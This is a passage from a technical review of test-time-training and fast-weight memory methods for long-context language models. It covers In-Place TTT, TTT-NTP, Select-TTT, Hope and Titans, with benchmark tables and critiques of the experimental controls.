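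$W_{\text{down}}$ returns to its trained value at the end of the document. The updates use the additive rule from linear attention, with *z* as the key, so the program can compute a layer's changes for all chunks at once and then add them up in order. Chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens worked best in a model with 1.7 billion weights.

The target uses upcoming tokens because the memory is meant to help the model predict them. Suppose "47" follows the name "Zorba" early in a text. If the model writes the embedding of "47" under the *z* for "Zorba", the next "Zorba" moves the output towards "47". Writing the embedding of "Zorba" itself wouldn't do this. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for a single block, assuming that different embeddings barely overlap. For example, if embeddings have length 1 and overlap by 0.01, the two *z* vectors have a dot product of 0.5, and η is 1, then the score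 for "47" rises by 0.5 when the target is the next token and by at most 0.005 when it is the current token. But full attention can already look up what followed "Zorba" last time, so the proof doesn't show that a model with full attention needs the memory.

Further training starts with the filter at zero. The first writes are therefore zero too, and the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

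The fast matrices in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 hold 352 million weights. At two bytes each, they take up 705 MB, as much as the cache for about 5,400 tokens. The model needs this memory in addition to the cache, because it keeps full attention. Feng and colleagues report a negligible effect on speed and memory for texts of 8K to 128K tokens, but they processed one text at a time. Processing several texts at once requires a separate copy of the fast matrices for each text.

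### Small gains over the same training

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on another 20 billion tokens in 32K-token sequences, then on 15 billion in 128K-token sequences. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B got only the first stage, which for Llama was about 0.13% of its original pretraining. The controls had the same training. The table shows how many percentage points the updates added to scores on RULER.

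| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +4.4 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +2.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +2.7 | – | – |

The gains are fairly consistent but mostly below 1 point up to 32K. The largest one may partly reflect an odd control score, since the Qwen3-4B control did slightly worse at 64K (74.3%) than at 128K (74.8%). YaRN, an existing method that rescales a model's position information for longer texts, helps much more at 64K than the weight updates do. It raised the Qwen3-14B control from 67.9% to 81.3%, and adding the weight updates to YaRN gained another 1.2 points.

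The published settings also raise doubt about how much the writes contribute to Qwen3-4B's gain. To keep the memory stable, Feng and colleagues limited the norm of each chunk's change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to 0.00001. If the matrix's own entries are typically around 0.02, 128 such changes could alter the layer's output by only about 0.1%, even for a perfectly matched *z*. The learning rate may make the changes much larger, or the published limit may be a misprint. If neither is the case, most of the gain probably comes from what the slow weights learned during the further training. Testing the converted model with its writes turned off would settle this, but Feng and colleagues report no such test.

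The updates made a bigger difference in 4-billion-weight models that Feng and colleagues pretrained from scratch on 120 billion tokens. At 8K tokens, they raised the RULER score from 9.9% to 26.8% in a model with sliding-window attention, and from 38.1% to 43.8% in one with full attention. This suggests that the memory is most useful when attention can't reach the whole text. In the converted models, attention can reach all of it, which may be why they gained so little.

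### Writing the next hidden state

TTT-NTP, published by Ouyang and colleagues in June 2026, keeps the fast down-projection but changes the target. The new target is the vector that enters the same layer's MLP at the next position, passed through a trained matrix. Unlike a token's embedding, which is the same in every text, this vector also reflects what came before the token.

When the model has to answer a question, the program uses a different write from the one in training. The model first reads the whole prompt. The program then finds the change to the matrix that best fits the targets for the last 8,192 tokens:

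$$\min_{\Delta W} \; \lVert Y - (W_{\text{down}} + \Delta W) X \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

The columns of *X* are the *z* vectors and the columns of *Y* are their targets. The program adds at most a tenth of this change to the matrix, and the model writes its answer with the changed weights. Like the Mesa layer, this method accounts for the overlap between keys. A single additive write at this point cut Llama's average RULER score from 55.8% to 12.6%.

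The table shows average RULER scores for texts of 4K to 32K tokens. All the models except the originals had the same further training.

| Model | Original | Control | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8% | 49.9% | 51.8% | 59.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6% | 62.9% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 71.4% |

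Ouyang and colleagues emphasize the gains of 2.9 to 4.1 points over the original models. The gains over the controls are 2.6 to 10.7 points, because further training alone made three of the models worse. The conversion changed average scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge by at most about a point.

The final write may not explain the whole gain, since the paper doesn't test the trained model without it. In a 32K prompt, the write uses only the last quarter of the text, so it can't directly store a detail from the first three quarters. It may instead help the model use details that attention retrieves from the earlier text.

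In-Place TTT did no better than the controls overall, which seems to contradict Feng and colleagues. But Ouyang and colleagues trained each model on 0.1 to 2 billion tokens. For Llama, this was a fiftieth of what Feng and colleagues used, and Mistral got only about 50 training steps. If the filter started at zero, it may not have had time to learn. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the filter's input as hidden states instead of embeddings. The retest therefore suggests only that In-Place TTT doesn't work after very brief training.

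On LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about real documents, further training alone matched most of TTT-NTP's 5.6-point gain. Ouyang and colleagues used 215 questions and cut the documents to 32K tokens. Llama originally scored 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored 29.3% with further training alone and 31.2% with TTT-NTP, a difference of 1.9 points, or four questions.

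The paper doesn't report how much time or memory the method uses. For each prompt, the program has to solve a system of equations with up to 8,192 unknowns in each fast layer, so the extra computation may be noticeable for short answers.

Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Let's (not) Just Put Things in Context*, avoid conversion training altogether. Their method, qTTT, takes a few gradient steps on parts of the prompt before answering. They report average gains of 12.6 and 14.1 points for Qwen3-4B on parts of two long-document benchmarks. On RULER, Ouyang and colleagues found that qTTT raised Qwen3-4B's score by only 0.6 points and lowered Mistral's by 4.7. Both results could be right, since the benchmarks differ, but the large gains don't carry over to every long-context task.

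### Choosing what to write once the question is known

In-Place TTT writes every chunk into the weights with equal strength, even if only one contains anything useful. *Select-TTT*, from October 2026, tests In-Place TTT on LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions about chat histories of about 115K tokens each. The updates raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B only from 33.4% to 33.6% and lowered that of Qwen3-4B from 27.2% to 25.4%.

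The researchers then used the benchmark's labels to find the chunks that contained the answers. Writing those chunks more strongly raised Llama's accuracy to 37.8%, while writing the other chunks more strongly lowered it to as little as 29.6%.

In real use there are no such labels, so the program estimates relevance from the question. It applies the model's output layer to the hidden vectors in each chunk and measures how much probability they give to the question's words. The chunk's score *s* is the average loss on those words over the best tenth of its positions, so a lower score means a more relevant chunk. With *T* chunks, the program multiplies the strength of each write by

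$$\lambda_i = T \, \frac{\exp(-s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(-s_j/\tau)}$$

up to a maximum of 10. With τ = 0.1, four chunks with scores of 5.0, 5.1, 5.3 and 5.5 get multipliers of about 2.8, 1.0, 0.14 and 0.02. The average stays at 1, so the program redistributes the writing without increasing it.

This raised accuracy to 37.4% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's score almost matched the best result with the true labels, even though the top-ranked chunk contained the answer only 20% of the time. Concentrating the writes on a few chunks may therefore help even when those chunks don't contain the answer. Shuffling the multipliers among the chunks would test this.

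These comparisons used the original models as baselines. A second experiment added a proper control. The researchers trained each version for 5,000 steps on questions about documents of 8K to 65K tokens, then tested it on LongMemEval-S:

| Model | Original | Control | In-Place TTT | Selective writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.2% | 35.0% | 35.6% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 35.4% | 36.6% | 39.8% |

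Further training alone accounts for 7.8 of the 10.2 points Qwen3-4B gained. The remaining 2.4 points amount to 12 questions, and selective writing's lead over the control ranged from −0.4 to 3.2 points at earlier checkpoints. The evidence that selective writing helps is stronger for Llama, where it led at every checkpoint and finished 4.4 points ahead.

A drawback of selective writing is that the program needs the question before it can write anything. It has to score and write the chunks again for each new question about the same history, so the model can't prepare a memory in advance and reuse it.

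*Select-TTT* reports negligible extra time and memory for Qwen3-4B, which is surprising for shorter texts. The program applies the output layer, which has 389 million weights, to every token in six layers. This adds about 2.3 billion multiplications per token, more than half as many as the rest of the model's weights require. The addition matters less in very long texts because attention takes so much computation there.

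### Training the memory on later questions

A memory can also be trained to keep facts for questions that it hasn't seen yet. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) used models that already had a fixed-size memory rather than converting ordinary transformers. They kept each model's update rule and changed the outer loop.

Training a model to predict the next token does little to teach it to remember facts that don't help predict the text that follows. Kim and Kothari therefore generated long event logs from text games. In one example, a key is in a pantry and later moves to a bedroom. After at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 changes to the game world, they ask the model where the key is. They ask the question on a temporary copy of the memory and then discard the copy, so the answer never enters the log. The questions cover both facts that changed and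 facts that stayed the same.

The control was trained on the same logs without questions. The tests used texts of up to 8K tokens. BABILong requires models to combine facts hidden among irrelevant text, and the needle test comes from RULER.

| Model | Test | Original | Control | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, 760 million weights | BABILong | 21.5% | 25.6% | 31.1% |
| LaCT, 760 million weights | Needle | 85.2% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
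| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion weights | BABILong | 18.7% | 21.2% | 22.5% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion weights | Needle | 80.4% | 80.2% | 83.5% |

On separate tests at 8K and 16K tokens, RWKV-7 with 1.5 billion weights scored 4.6 points higher than its control on BABILong and 7.0 points higher on needle tests. The method adds no time or memory when the model is in use. Training takes more computation than it does for the control, because each log comes with 2 to 12 questions and each question needs its own branch. Each result comes from a single training run, and DeltaNet's gain on BABILong is small enough to be chance.

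A more serious problem is that the control was never trained to answer questions. Part of the gain could come from learning to give a short answer and stop, especially since BABILong also includes questions about where people and objects are. A better control would be trained on the same questions, placed immediately after the relevant events. Kim and Kothari report mixed results from varying the timing of questions, so the delay may not be the cause of the gain.

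## Hope: several update speeds and self-generated updates

In the designs so far, a weight either stays fixed while the model is in use or changes after every token or chunk. Hope adds weights that change at rates between these two. It also lets the parts that produce keys, values and learning rates change as the model reads. Both ideas come from Nested Learning, a way of describing neural networks, which Behrouz and colleagues published together with Hope.

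### Attention and frozen MLPs as opposite extremes

Nested Learning treats a model and its optimizer as a set of learning problems, each with its own data, loss and update frequency. The frequency is the number of updates per data point. In a transformer that has finished training, the MLPs have a frequency of 0. Attention has a frequency of infinity, because it stores no solution that it could adjust and instead solves its problem again for every query:

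$$\min_{y} \; \sum_{i} s(k_i, q)\, \lVert v_i - y \rVert^2$$

Here *s* measures how well a key matches the query. The best *y* is the average of the values weighted by *s*, and this average is the output of attention.

The optimizer fits the same description. For a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, the gradient is $\delta x^\top$, where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A training step is therefore

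$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \delta\, x^\top,$$

which is the additive write of linear attention with *x* as the key and −ηδ as the value. Pretraining stores under each input a record of how the output should have changed. Unlike the values in linear attention, δ depends on the current weights, so the layer helps to generate its own training targets. Momentum adds another memory, which stores recent gradients.

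These equivalences are sound, but they redescribe existing methods and don't show that any new one will work better. They are useful in practice because they draw attention to update speeds between zero and infinity. Behrouz and colleagues first used such a speed in an optimizer called M3, which has an extra momentum term that changes only once in many steps. M3 reached a lower loss than the standard optimizers AdamW and Muon on an image-recognition task, but trained language models more slowly than Muon. Hope uses these intermediate update speeds in the model itself.

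### A chain of MLPs

The continuum memory system replaces the single MLP in a transformer block with a chain of them:

$$y_t = \text{MLP}_3(\text{MLP}_2(\text{MLP}_1(x_t)))$$

Each MLP has its own interval. After every $C_\ell$ tokens, MLP number ℓ takes one step using the gradients from all the tokens since its last update:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell - \sum_{\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\, \nabla L_t(W_\ell)$$

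In a language model, *L* is the next-token loss. This part of Hope therefore resembles TTT-E2E with several chunk sizes instead of one. For a text of 16,384 tokens, three intervals would give:

| Interval | Updates | Updates that can affect predictions within the text |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 32 | 31 |
| 2,048 tokens | 8 | 7 |
| 8,192 tokens | 2 | 1 |

Each MLP's final update comes after the last token, too late to help with this text. In a text of fewer than 8,192 tokens, the slowest MLP wouldn't change at all.

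Behrouz and colleagues argue that the chain is efficient because few weights change at a time and the model can process the tokens between two updates in parallel, as in other chunked designs.

The paper describes three ways to connect the MLPs. In the nested version, a faster MLP returns to its starting value when its stretch of context ends, and the next slower level learns that starting value. The sequential version doesn't reset the MLPs, and the outer loop trains all their starting values together. In the independent version, the MLPs all read the same input rather than forming a chain, and the model combines their outputs, for example in a weighted sum.

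### Whether slower MLPs preserve what faster ones lose

Behrouz and colleagues argue for several update speeds because a slower MLP may still hold what a fast one has overwritten. They add that the knowledge can then return to the fast MLP, because backpropagation connects the starting values of all the MLPs. They describe this as a loop through time that makes important knowledge hard to forget.

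A memory with one weight shows the effect of the update interval alone. Suppose the right value is 1 for eight tokens and then 0 for eight more. The gradient is the weight minus the right value, the learning rate is 0.1, and the weight starts at 0. The fast version updates after every token, and the slow version adds up eight gradients before each update.

| | After 8 tokens with value 1 | After 7 tokens with value 0 | After 8 tokens with value 0 |
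|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The slow weight keeps the old value unchanged until its next update, then loses more of it than the fast weight does. Both versions use every token, so a longer interval delays forgetting without reducing it. A smaller learning rate would reduce forgetting, but the weight would also store less. At a rate of 0.02, the slow weight would keep 84% of its stored value through the second update, but that value would be only 0.16 to begin with. In a real model, old and new material may affect different weights, so the loss could be less severe.

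The idea that a fast MLP can regain forgotten knowledge from a slower one is harder to defend. The outer loop sets the starting values, and it normally stops when training ends. After that, a fast MLP can relearn something only through the next-token loss. If a slower MLP already supplies the right prediction, that loss is low, so the gradient for relearning is small.

On Google's research blog, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) says the approach aims to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper concludes more cautiously that forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some things to make room for others.

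### Memories that generate their own targets

The other half of Hope is a modified Titans. In the original, the matrices that produce keys and values stay fixed in use. A word therefore gets the same key in the first layer whatever the text is about, apart from the effect of its immediate neighbors. Hope replaces the matrices with small memories that change during reading:

$$k_t = M_k(x_t), \quad v_t = M_v(x_t), \quad \eta_t = M_\eta(x_t), \quad \alpha_t = M_\alpha(x_t), \quad o_t = M_{\text{mem}}(q_t)$$

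$M_\eta$ produces the learning rate, and $M_\alpha$ produces the fraction of old content to keep. $M_{\text{mem}}$ is the main memory, which the model reads with the query *q*.

These extra memories need something to learn. The text doesn't contain a right answer for what $M_k$ should return, so each memory makes its own target by taking the current value vector as input. Writing *M* for any of the five:

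$$\hat{v}_t = M(v_t), \qquad M \leftarrow M\left(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) - \eta_t \nabla \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert M(k_t) - \hat{v}_t \rVert^2$$

The bracketed term shrinks the memory and erases part of what it stores under the current key, much as Gated DeltaNet does. The last term is an ordinary gradient step towards the target. Behrouz and colleagues call the combination Delta Gradient Descent.

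If *M* is a matrix and the key has length 1, both terms of the rule subtract the old answer, so the new answer is $(\alpha - 2\eta)$ times the old one plus η times the target. Oddly, with α = 1 and an unchanging target, the answer would settle at half the target. The outer loop trains the model with this rule in place, so the model can presumably compensate.

In Hope, each memory is a two-layer network that adds its input back to its output. So that training can run in parallel, Hope computes all the keys, values, rates and targets for a chunk using the memories as they were at the start of that chunk. The way the model learns therefore changes only between chunks. The main memory has one chunk size, and the other memories share another.

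Much of Hope stays fixed. People chose the form of the update and the chunk sizes, and the outer loop sets the starting values. The paper's text also describes the query projection, $q_t = W_q x_t$, as the only one that doesn't adapt, although the update equation includes a memory for queries and one experiment tests the effect of removing it. In the blog post, Behrouz and Mirrokni say that Hope has "infinite, looped learning levels", but in the equations each update involves only one round of self-generated targets.

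Hope feeds the output of the self-modifying Titans into the chain of MLPs. The Titans part has a small capacity and a complicated learning rule, while the MLP chain has a large capacity and a simple rule. A variant called Hope-Attention replaces the Titans part with full attention.

### When self-generated updates grow out of control

A memory that sets its own targets and learning rates can amplify its own errors. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, ran into this when they built an image-recognition model from the self-modifying half of Hope, without the chain of MLPs. They used matrices instead of small networks, which makes the problem easy to see. The error is then $Mk - Mv$, and the whole update reduces to a multiplication:

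$$M \leftarrow M\,T_t, \qquad T_t = \alpha_t I - \eta_t (2k_t - v_t)\, k_t^\top$$

Suppose the vectors have a single entry, with *k* = 1, *v* = −2, α = 0.9 and η = 0.6. Then *T* = 0.9 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.5, so the memory changes sign and its magnitude grows by half. Ten such tokens would make it about 58 times as large. The growth can also reinforce itself, because the enlarged memories produce the next keys, values and rates.

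Peng and colleagues address this by limiting the learning rate in two ways. A soft cap keeps it below $(1-\alpha)/\lVert k - v \rVert$, and a spectral clamp keeps it at or below $2\alpha/\lVert k \rVert^2$. In the example, the soft cap lowers η from 0.6 to 0.033, and *T* becomes 0.77. They prove that with both limits and token-by-token updates, the overall size of a memory cannot grow, and they prove a similar result for chunked updates.

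To stay stable, a model that has to retain old content for a long time can write new content only slowly. If a memory keeps 99% of its content at each token and the key and value differ by a distance of 1, the cap holds the learning rate below 0.01. This limit may be a bigger problem for long texts than for images.

The formula also shows that $T_t$ is the same for all five memories. Each memory equals its starting value times the same running product, so the five hold much less independent information about the input than their total size suggests. This doesn't necessarily apply to the small networks in the original Hope.

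In tests on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, training failed without the soft cap. Removing the clamp did not affect accuracy, probably because it was rarely active. The full model classified 82.3% of the images correctly, compared with 81.7% for an otherwise identical model without self-modification. In that version, the parts that produce keys, values and rates stayed fixed within each image, while the main memory still changed. VisionHOPE matched or slightly beat competing image models of similar size. Its largest version scored 85.6%, and the best alternatives scored 85.5%.

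### Continual learning with converted Llama models

Behrouz and colleagues tested continual learning on Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights. They gave the existing MLPs different update speeds, using the pretrained weights as starting values, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The control had the same further training but kept ordinary MLPs and learned only from its prompt. The paper labels the converted models "Hope", but they are Hope-Attention models, which keep full attention and have no self-modifying Titans. Their results therefore concern only the chain of MLPs.

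In class-incremental learning, new categories arrive in stages and the model has to keep recognizing the old ones. The tests used three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC | Requests to a digital assistant | 150 |
| Banking | Questions from bank customers | 77 |
| DBpedia | Topics of Wikipedia articles | 70 |

In the paper's graphs, Hope-Attention is the most accurate on all three, ahead of the control, elastic weight consolidation (which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks) and InCA (which gives the language model an external learner). The lead over the control is good evidence that the changing MLPs help. The other two methods differ from Hope-Attention in many ways, so its lead over them doesn't justify Behrouz and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge transfer between the speeds is critical.

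A translation experiment tests the preservation argument more directly. The models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, a small language of Indonesia, into English from material in the context. Hope-Attention did as well as the control or better when the models learned each language separately. When they learned one language after the other, the control lost most of what it had gained from the context. Each extra update speed reduced this loss, and a model with three added speeds almost matched the scores the control got when it learned the languages separately.

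This is the best evidence for the chain, but adding speeds also adds weights that can change. A comparison with a model that has the same number of changing MLPs, all updating at one speed, would show how much the different speeds contribute. The control's collapse is surprising for a model with full attention, unless the material for both languages didn't fit in its window.

Behrouz and colleagues varied the update speeds in three further tests: a needle test with several keys, 200 questions about long patient records, and questions about research papers. Every version of Hope-Attention beat both the control and DuoAttention, a method that makes attention more efficient. Versions with more levels generally did better.

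The effect of the slowest speed is harder to interpret. The paper reports that performance falls as the "lowest frequency" rises, and explains that the slowest MLP is a weaker long-term memory when it updates more often. But it also recommends a setting of 2K over 512 because 2K is much more efficient and almost as good. That makes sense only if the numbers count the tokens between updates, so that 2K means less frequent updates. In that case, the slowest MLP worked slightly better when it updated more often, which contradicts the paper's explanation.

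### Long texts with models trained from scratch

For the long-context tests, Behrouz and colleagues trained full Hope, Hope-Attention and several competitors from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The table shows averages over five needle tests, in which the model must retrieve a number, a long identifier, or one or more of several items planted in a long text.

| Model | Attention | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K |
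|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Full | 70.8% | 66.6% | 49.5% |
| Hope-Attention | Full | 70.5% | 66.8% | 50.6% |
| Hope | None | 53.0% | 40.3% | 28.7% |
| Titans | None | 49.5% | 37.2% | 24.5% |
| RWKV-7 | None | 43.1% | 21.0% | 8.7% |

Hope consistently scores 3 to 4 points higher than Titans, but both are far behind the models with attention. Adding the chain of MLPs to a transformer made almost no difference. The paper says that Hope-Attention outperforms the transformer, but most of that advantage comes from a sixth test, finding a passkey in simple filler, where Hope-Attention scored 100% at every length and the transformer only 76% to 89%. The transformer's score is odd, because it found a number 94% to 100% of the time in the next test, which is normally harder.

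On six tests of recalling facts from shorter texts, the transformer averaged 47.2%, Hope 40.4% and Titans 38.3%. The largest gap was on FDA, a test of extracting information from documents, where the transformer scored 67.3% and Hope 41.9%.

Hope's most striking result is on BABILong, where it kept performing well up to 10 million tokens. Titans and another small memory model, ARMT, were competitive up to 1 million tokens, after which their performance dropped quickly. GPT-4 and other large models failed at around 128K to 256K tokens, but unlike the small models, they had no training on the task. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that all the small models, including Hope, can do much worse without this training. Most of each text is filler, which a trained model can learn to ignore. Success at 10 million tokens therefore shows that Hope can select relevant information from a very long text,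 but doesn't show that it could recall an arbitrary detail.

Hope also scored 100% on six tests of recognizing patterns in strings, including parity. The transformer failed three of them, and DeltaNet was almost perfect on parity for one set of strings but scored only 10% on the other. The paper says that Hope's training can run in parallel "when it is needed", so it is unclear whether the model used chunks in these tests. Chunks can remove the step-by-step updates that such tasks require, as the swaps example showed.

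### Two sets of language-modeling scores

There are two versions of the language-modeling results. Behrouz and colleagues presented a shortened paper at the NeurIPS conference and refer readers to the longer one, which reports better scores for Hope. The table shows WikiText perplexity.

| Model | Weights | Conference version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 760 million | 25.21 | 24.18 |
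| Titans | 760 million | 20.04 | 20.08 |
| Hope | 760 million | 20.53 | 18.68 |
| Transformer++ | 1.3 billion | 18.53 | 17.92 |
| Titans | 1.3 billion | 15.60 | 15.60 |
| Hope | 1.3 billion | 15.11 | 14.39 |

In the conference version, Titans has a lower perplexity than Hope at the smaller model size, but in the longer version Hope's perplexity is 7% to 8% lower at both sizes. Hope's average accuracy on common-sense and knowledge questions at 1.3 billion weights also rises from 57.2% to 58.0% between the two versions, while that of Titans stays at 56.8%.

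Hope's larger lead may come partly from its training data. The longer paper says that all models trained on a mixture of educational web text and long documents. Yet the scores for the larger Titans are the same as before, and the 760-million-weight TTT model has the same misprinted average as in the original Titans paper. This suggests that Behrouz and colleagues reused some older scores instead of retraining those models on the new mixture. The evidence that Hope beats Titans in ordinary language modeling is therefore weaker than it looks in the longer version's table, although Hope's accuracy was higher in both versions.

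An ablation shows which parts of Hope matter:

| Version | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hope | 12.24 | 58.1% |
| Fixed value projection | 13.90 | 55.1% |
| Fixed key projection | 13.77 | 56.9% |
| No forgetting | 13.71 | 57.2% |
| No momentum | 13.58 | 56.9% |
| Plain gradient descent | 13.41 | 56.5% |
| No continuum memory system | 13.04 | 57.3% |
| Fixed query projection | 12.19 | 57.4% |

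Letting the key and value projections change lowers perplexity about twice as much as the chain of MLPs does. Letting the query projection change doesn't improve perplexity, which supports the simpler version that keeps it fixed. These tests don't measure performance on long texts separately, and that is where the slower MLPs should be most useful.

### Small reproductions

When they submitted the conference paper, Behrouz and colleagues said they planned to release their code. smallhours19, who independently reproduced the model in *HOPE*, reports that no official code or weights exist. The reproduction has 30.6 million weights, and smallhours19 trained it on 0.3 billion bytes of web text in about seven hours on one graphics processor. To keep training stable, it needed several measures that the original paper doesn't mention, which fits the problem that Peng and colleagues found.

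The small model uses information from earlier in the text. In 40 trials, it predicted a planted detail better than a control by 2.59 bits per byte at a distance of 1,000 bytes, which means it gave each byte of the detail about six times as much probability. At 6,600 bytes, the advantage was 2.10 bits per byte, or about four times as much probability.

smallhours19's experiment is less informative about the slower MLPs. The three MLPs update every 512, 1,024 and 2,048 bytes, and the training sequences were 2,048 bytes long. Unless changes carried over between sequences, the slowest MLP updated only at the end of each one, and the outer loop never learned to make that update useful. smallhours19 describes performance on texts of 8,000 bytes as flat, but the reported loss rises from 1.66 to 1.96 bits per byte.

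A second project, *Nested Learning Reproduction*, by the GitHub user kmccleary3301, implements both Hope and Hope-Attention and checks individual update rules with automated tests. Its stable default setting doesn't send the outer loop's gradients through the memory writes, so the outer loop can't directly learn how a write will affect later predictions. The project doesn't aim to match the paper's full-scale results. Both reproductions show that programmers can build Hope from its published description, but neither tests Hope's advantage over Titans at the paper's model sizes.

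## What the updated weights store, and what they lose

TTT-E2E predicts long books slightly better than full attention does, but it rarely finds a detail that has left its attention window. Tandon and colleagues gave their 3-billion-weight models three needle tests from RULER, which hide a passkey in repeated filler, a number in ordinary text, or a UUID (a random 32-digit identifier) in ordinary text. At 128K tokens, full attention found the passkey 99% of the time, the number 86% and the UUID 64%, while TTT-E2E found them 6%, 5% and 3% of the time.

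The window alone would give about the same scores. It covers the last 8K tokens, which include half of the possible hiding places in a 16K text and a sixteenth of them in a 128K text.

| Text length | Share inside the window | TTT-E2E, passkey | TTT-E2E, number | Window only, passkey | Window only, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 50% | 46% | 43% | 50% | 43% |
| 32K | 25% | 24% | 28% | 26% | 28% |
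| 64K | 12.5% | 13% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| 128K | 6.25% | 6% | 5% | 7% | 5% |

The window-only model, a transformer with the same window but no weight updates, also scores close to TTT-E2E on UUIDs, so the updates added almost no exact recall. TTT-E2E can do the task when the whole text fits in the window. It then finds nearly every passkey and number, and 77% of the UUIDs, compared with 64% for full attention.

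### The conflict with Titans

Behrouz and colleagues report nearly the opposite for Titans. The table shows their results at 16K tokens, four times the length of the training texts. They label the third test "W", probably for "word", so it may differ from the UUID test.

| Model | Passkey | Number | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans, memory as a context | 98.4% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Titans, memory alone | 96.2% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
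| TTT layer | 88.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet | 71.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba 2 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The memory-alone version has no attention, so everything it retrieved must have come from its fast weights. The two studies differ in many ways that might explain the conflict:

| | Titans | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loss | Key-value binding | Next-token prediction |
| Fast weights | Separate memory modules | One MLP in each of the last quarter of blocks |
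| Control over each token's write | Own learning rate, momentum and forgetting | None, since each update averages 1,024 tokens |
| Reach of attention in pretraining | Limited, or no attention | The whole text |
| Model size | Up to 760 million weights | 3 billion weights |
| Training | Up to 30 billion tokens, in texts of 4K | 164 billion tokens, in texts of 8K and then 128K |
| Code | None released with the paper | Public |

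Model size and training length make the difference harder to explain, because Titans did better with smaller models and shorter texts. The inner loss can't fully explain it either. Tandon and colleagues also tested LaCT, which uses key-value binding, and it found no more than the window-only model at 16K and beyond.

A more promising explanation is that the memory never had to supply details during pretraining, because attention could reach every earlier token. Tandon and colleagues pretrained on texts of 8K tokens, the same length as the attention window. They used longer texts only in the final stage, which had about 5% as many tokens as pretraining. This would explain why Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet also scored about the same as the window-only model, even though their memories work quite differently from TTT-E2E's. Pretraining TTT-E2E with a window much shorter than the texts would test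 this explanation. Tandon and colleagues did try shorter windows, but they report only the loss.

Adjusting the weight update for each token may also matter. E²-TTT, which sets momentum and forgetting separately for each token, retrieved more from real documents than LaCT did. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* attributes this to E²-TTT's more expressive update rule. This supports the Titans scores only slightly, because the test texts had at most 2,000 tokens.

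The later Hope paper, from the same group, casts doubt on the Titans scores. It reports that Titans averaged 24.5% across five needle tests at 16K. If Titans had again scored about 80% on both numbers and identifiers, its average would have been at least 32%, even with zeros on the other three tests. The reimplementation by Di Nepi and colleagues can't settle the question because it was tested only on short texts.

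The missing code matters because a small programming mistake can produce an excellent needle score. In *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, Swamynathan (2026) withdrew large gains claimed for a model that combined test-time training with a cache of surprising tokens. The program had read the model's predictions one position too late, when the answer was already visible in the input. With this error, even a model trained on data that made retrieval impossible scored 100%. Nothing suggests that Titans has this problem, but outsiders can't check its original code.

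*Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026), a newer project that does have public code, adds Titans memories to the first four of the 16 layers in a 1-billion-weight Llama model. In those layers, attention covers only the current segment, so anything older has to come from the memory. At 32K tokens, the model found 100% of passkeys, 88% of numbers and 48% of UUIDs, far more than TTT-E2E did.

That comparison is unfair to TTT-E2E because Titan-Llama's other twelve layers keep full attention. Pan and Behrouz also report that Titan-Llama beat full attention on UUIDs at 8K and 16K, but the full-attention scores they use match those of Tandon and colleagues' transformer, not Llama's. Averaged over the three tests, Titan-Llama's score fell from 97.3% at 4K to 78.7% at 32K, while the original Llama's stayed above 99%.

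The memory may still help. When Pan and Behrouz limited attention without adding memory, the score fell to zero at 8K tokens and beyond. But they kept Llama's own weights frozen, so that version could not adapt to the limits. Training the new parts with their writes turned off would be a better control.

### The argument that the memory is linear attention

So far, the discussion has assumed that key-value binding stores associations, well or badly. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that this is the wrong picture. They present four observations from LaCT and ViTTT, an image-recognition model with fast weights:

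- **More training makes the model worse.** When a finished model takes extra inner-loop steps, the memory fits its keys and values better, but the model does worse at its actual task.
- **Gradient ascent works.** Models trained from scratch with the inner-loop gradient reversed do about as well, even though each step now makes the key-value fit worse.
- **Queries don't resemble keys.** In a LaCT model that draws objects from new angles, the two kinds of vector form separate clusters. The memory therefore has to answer queries unlike the keys it trained on.
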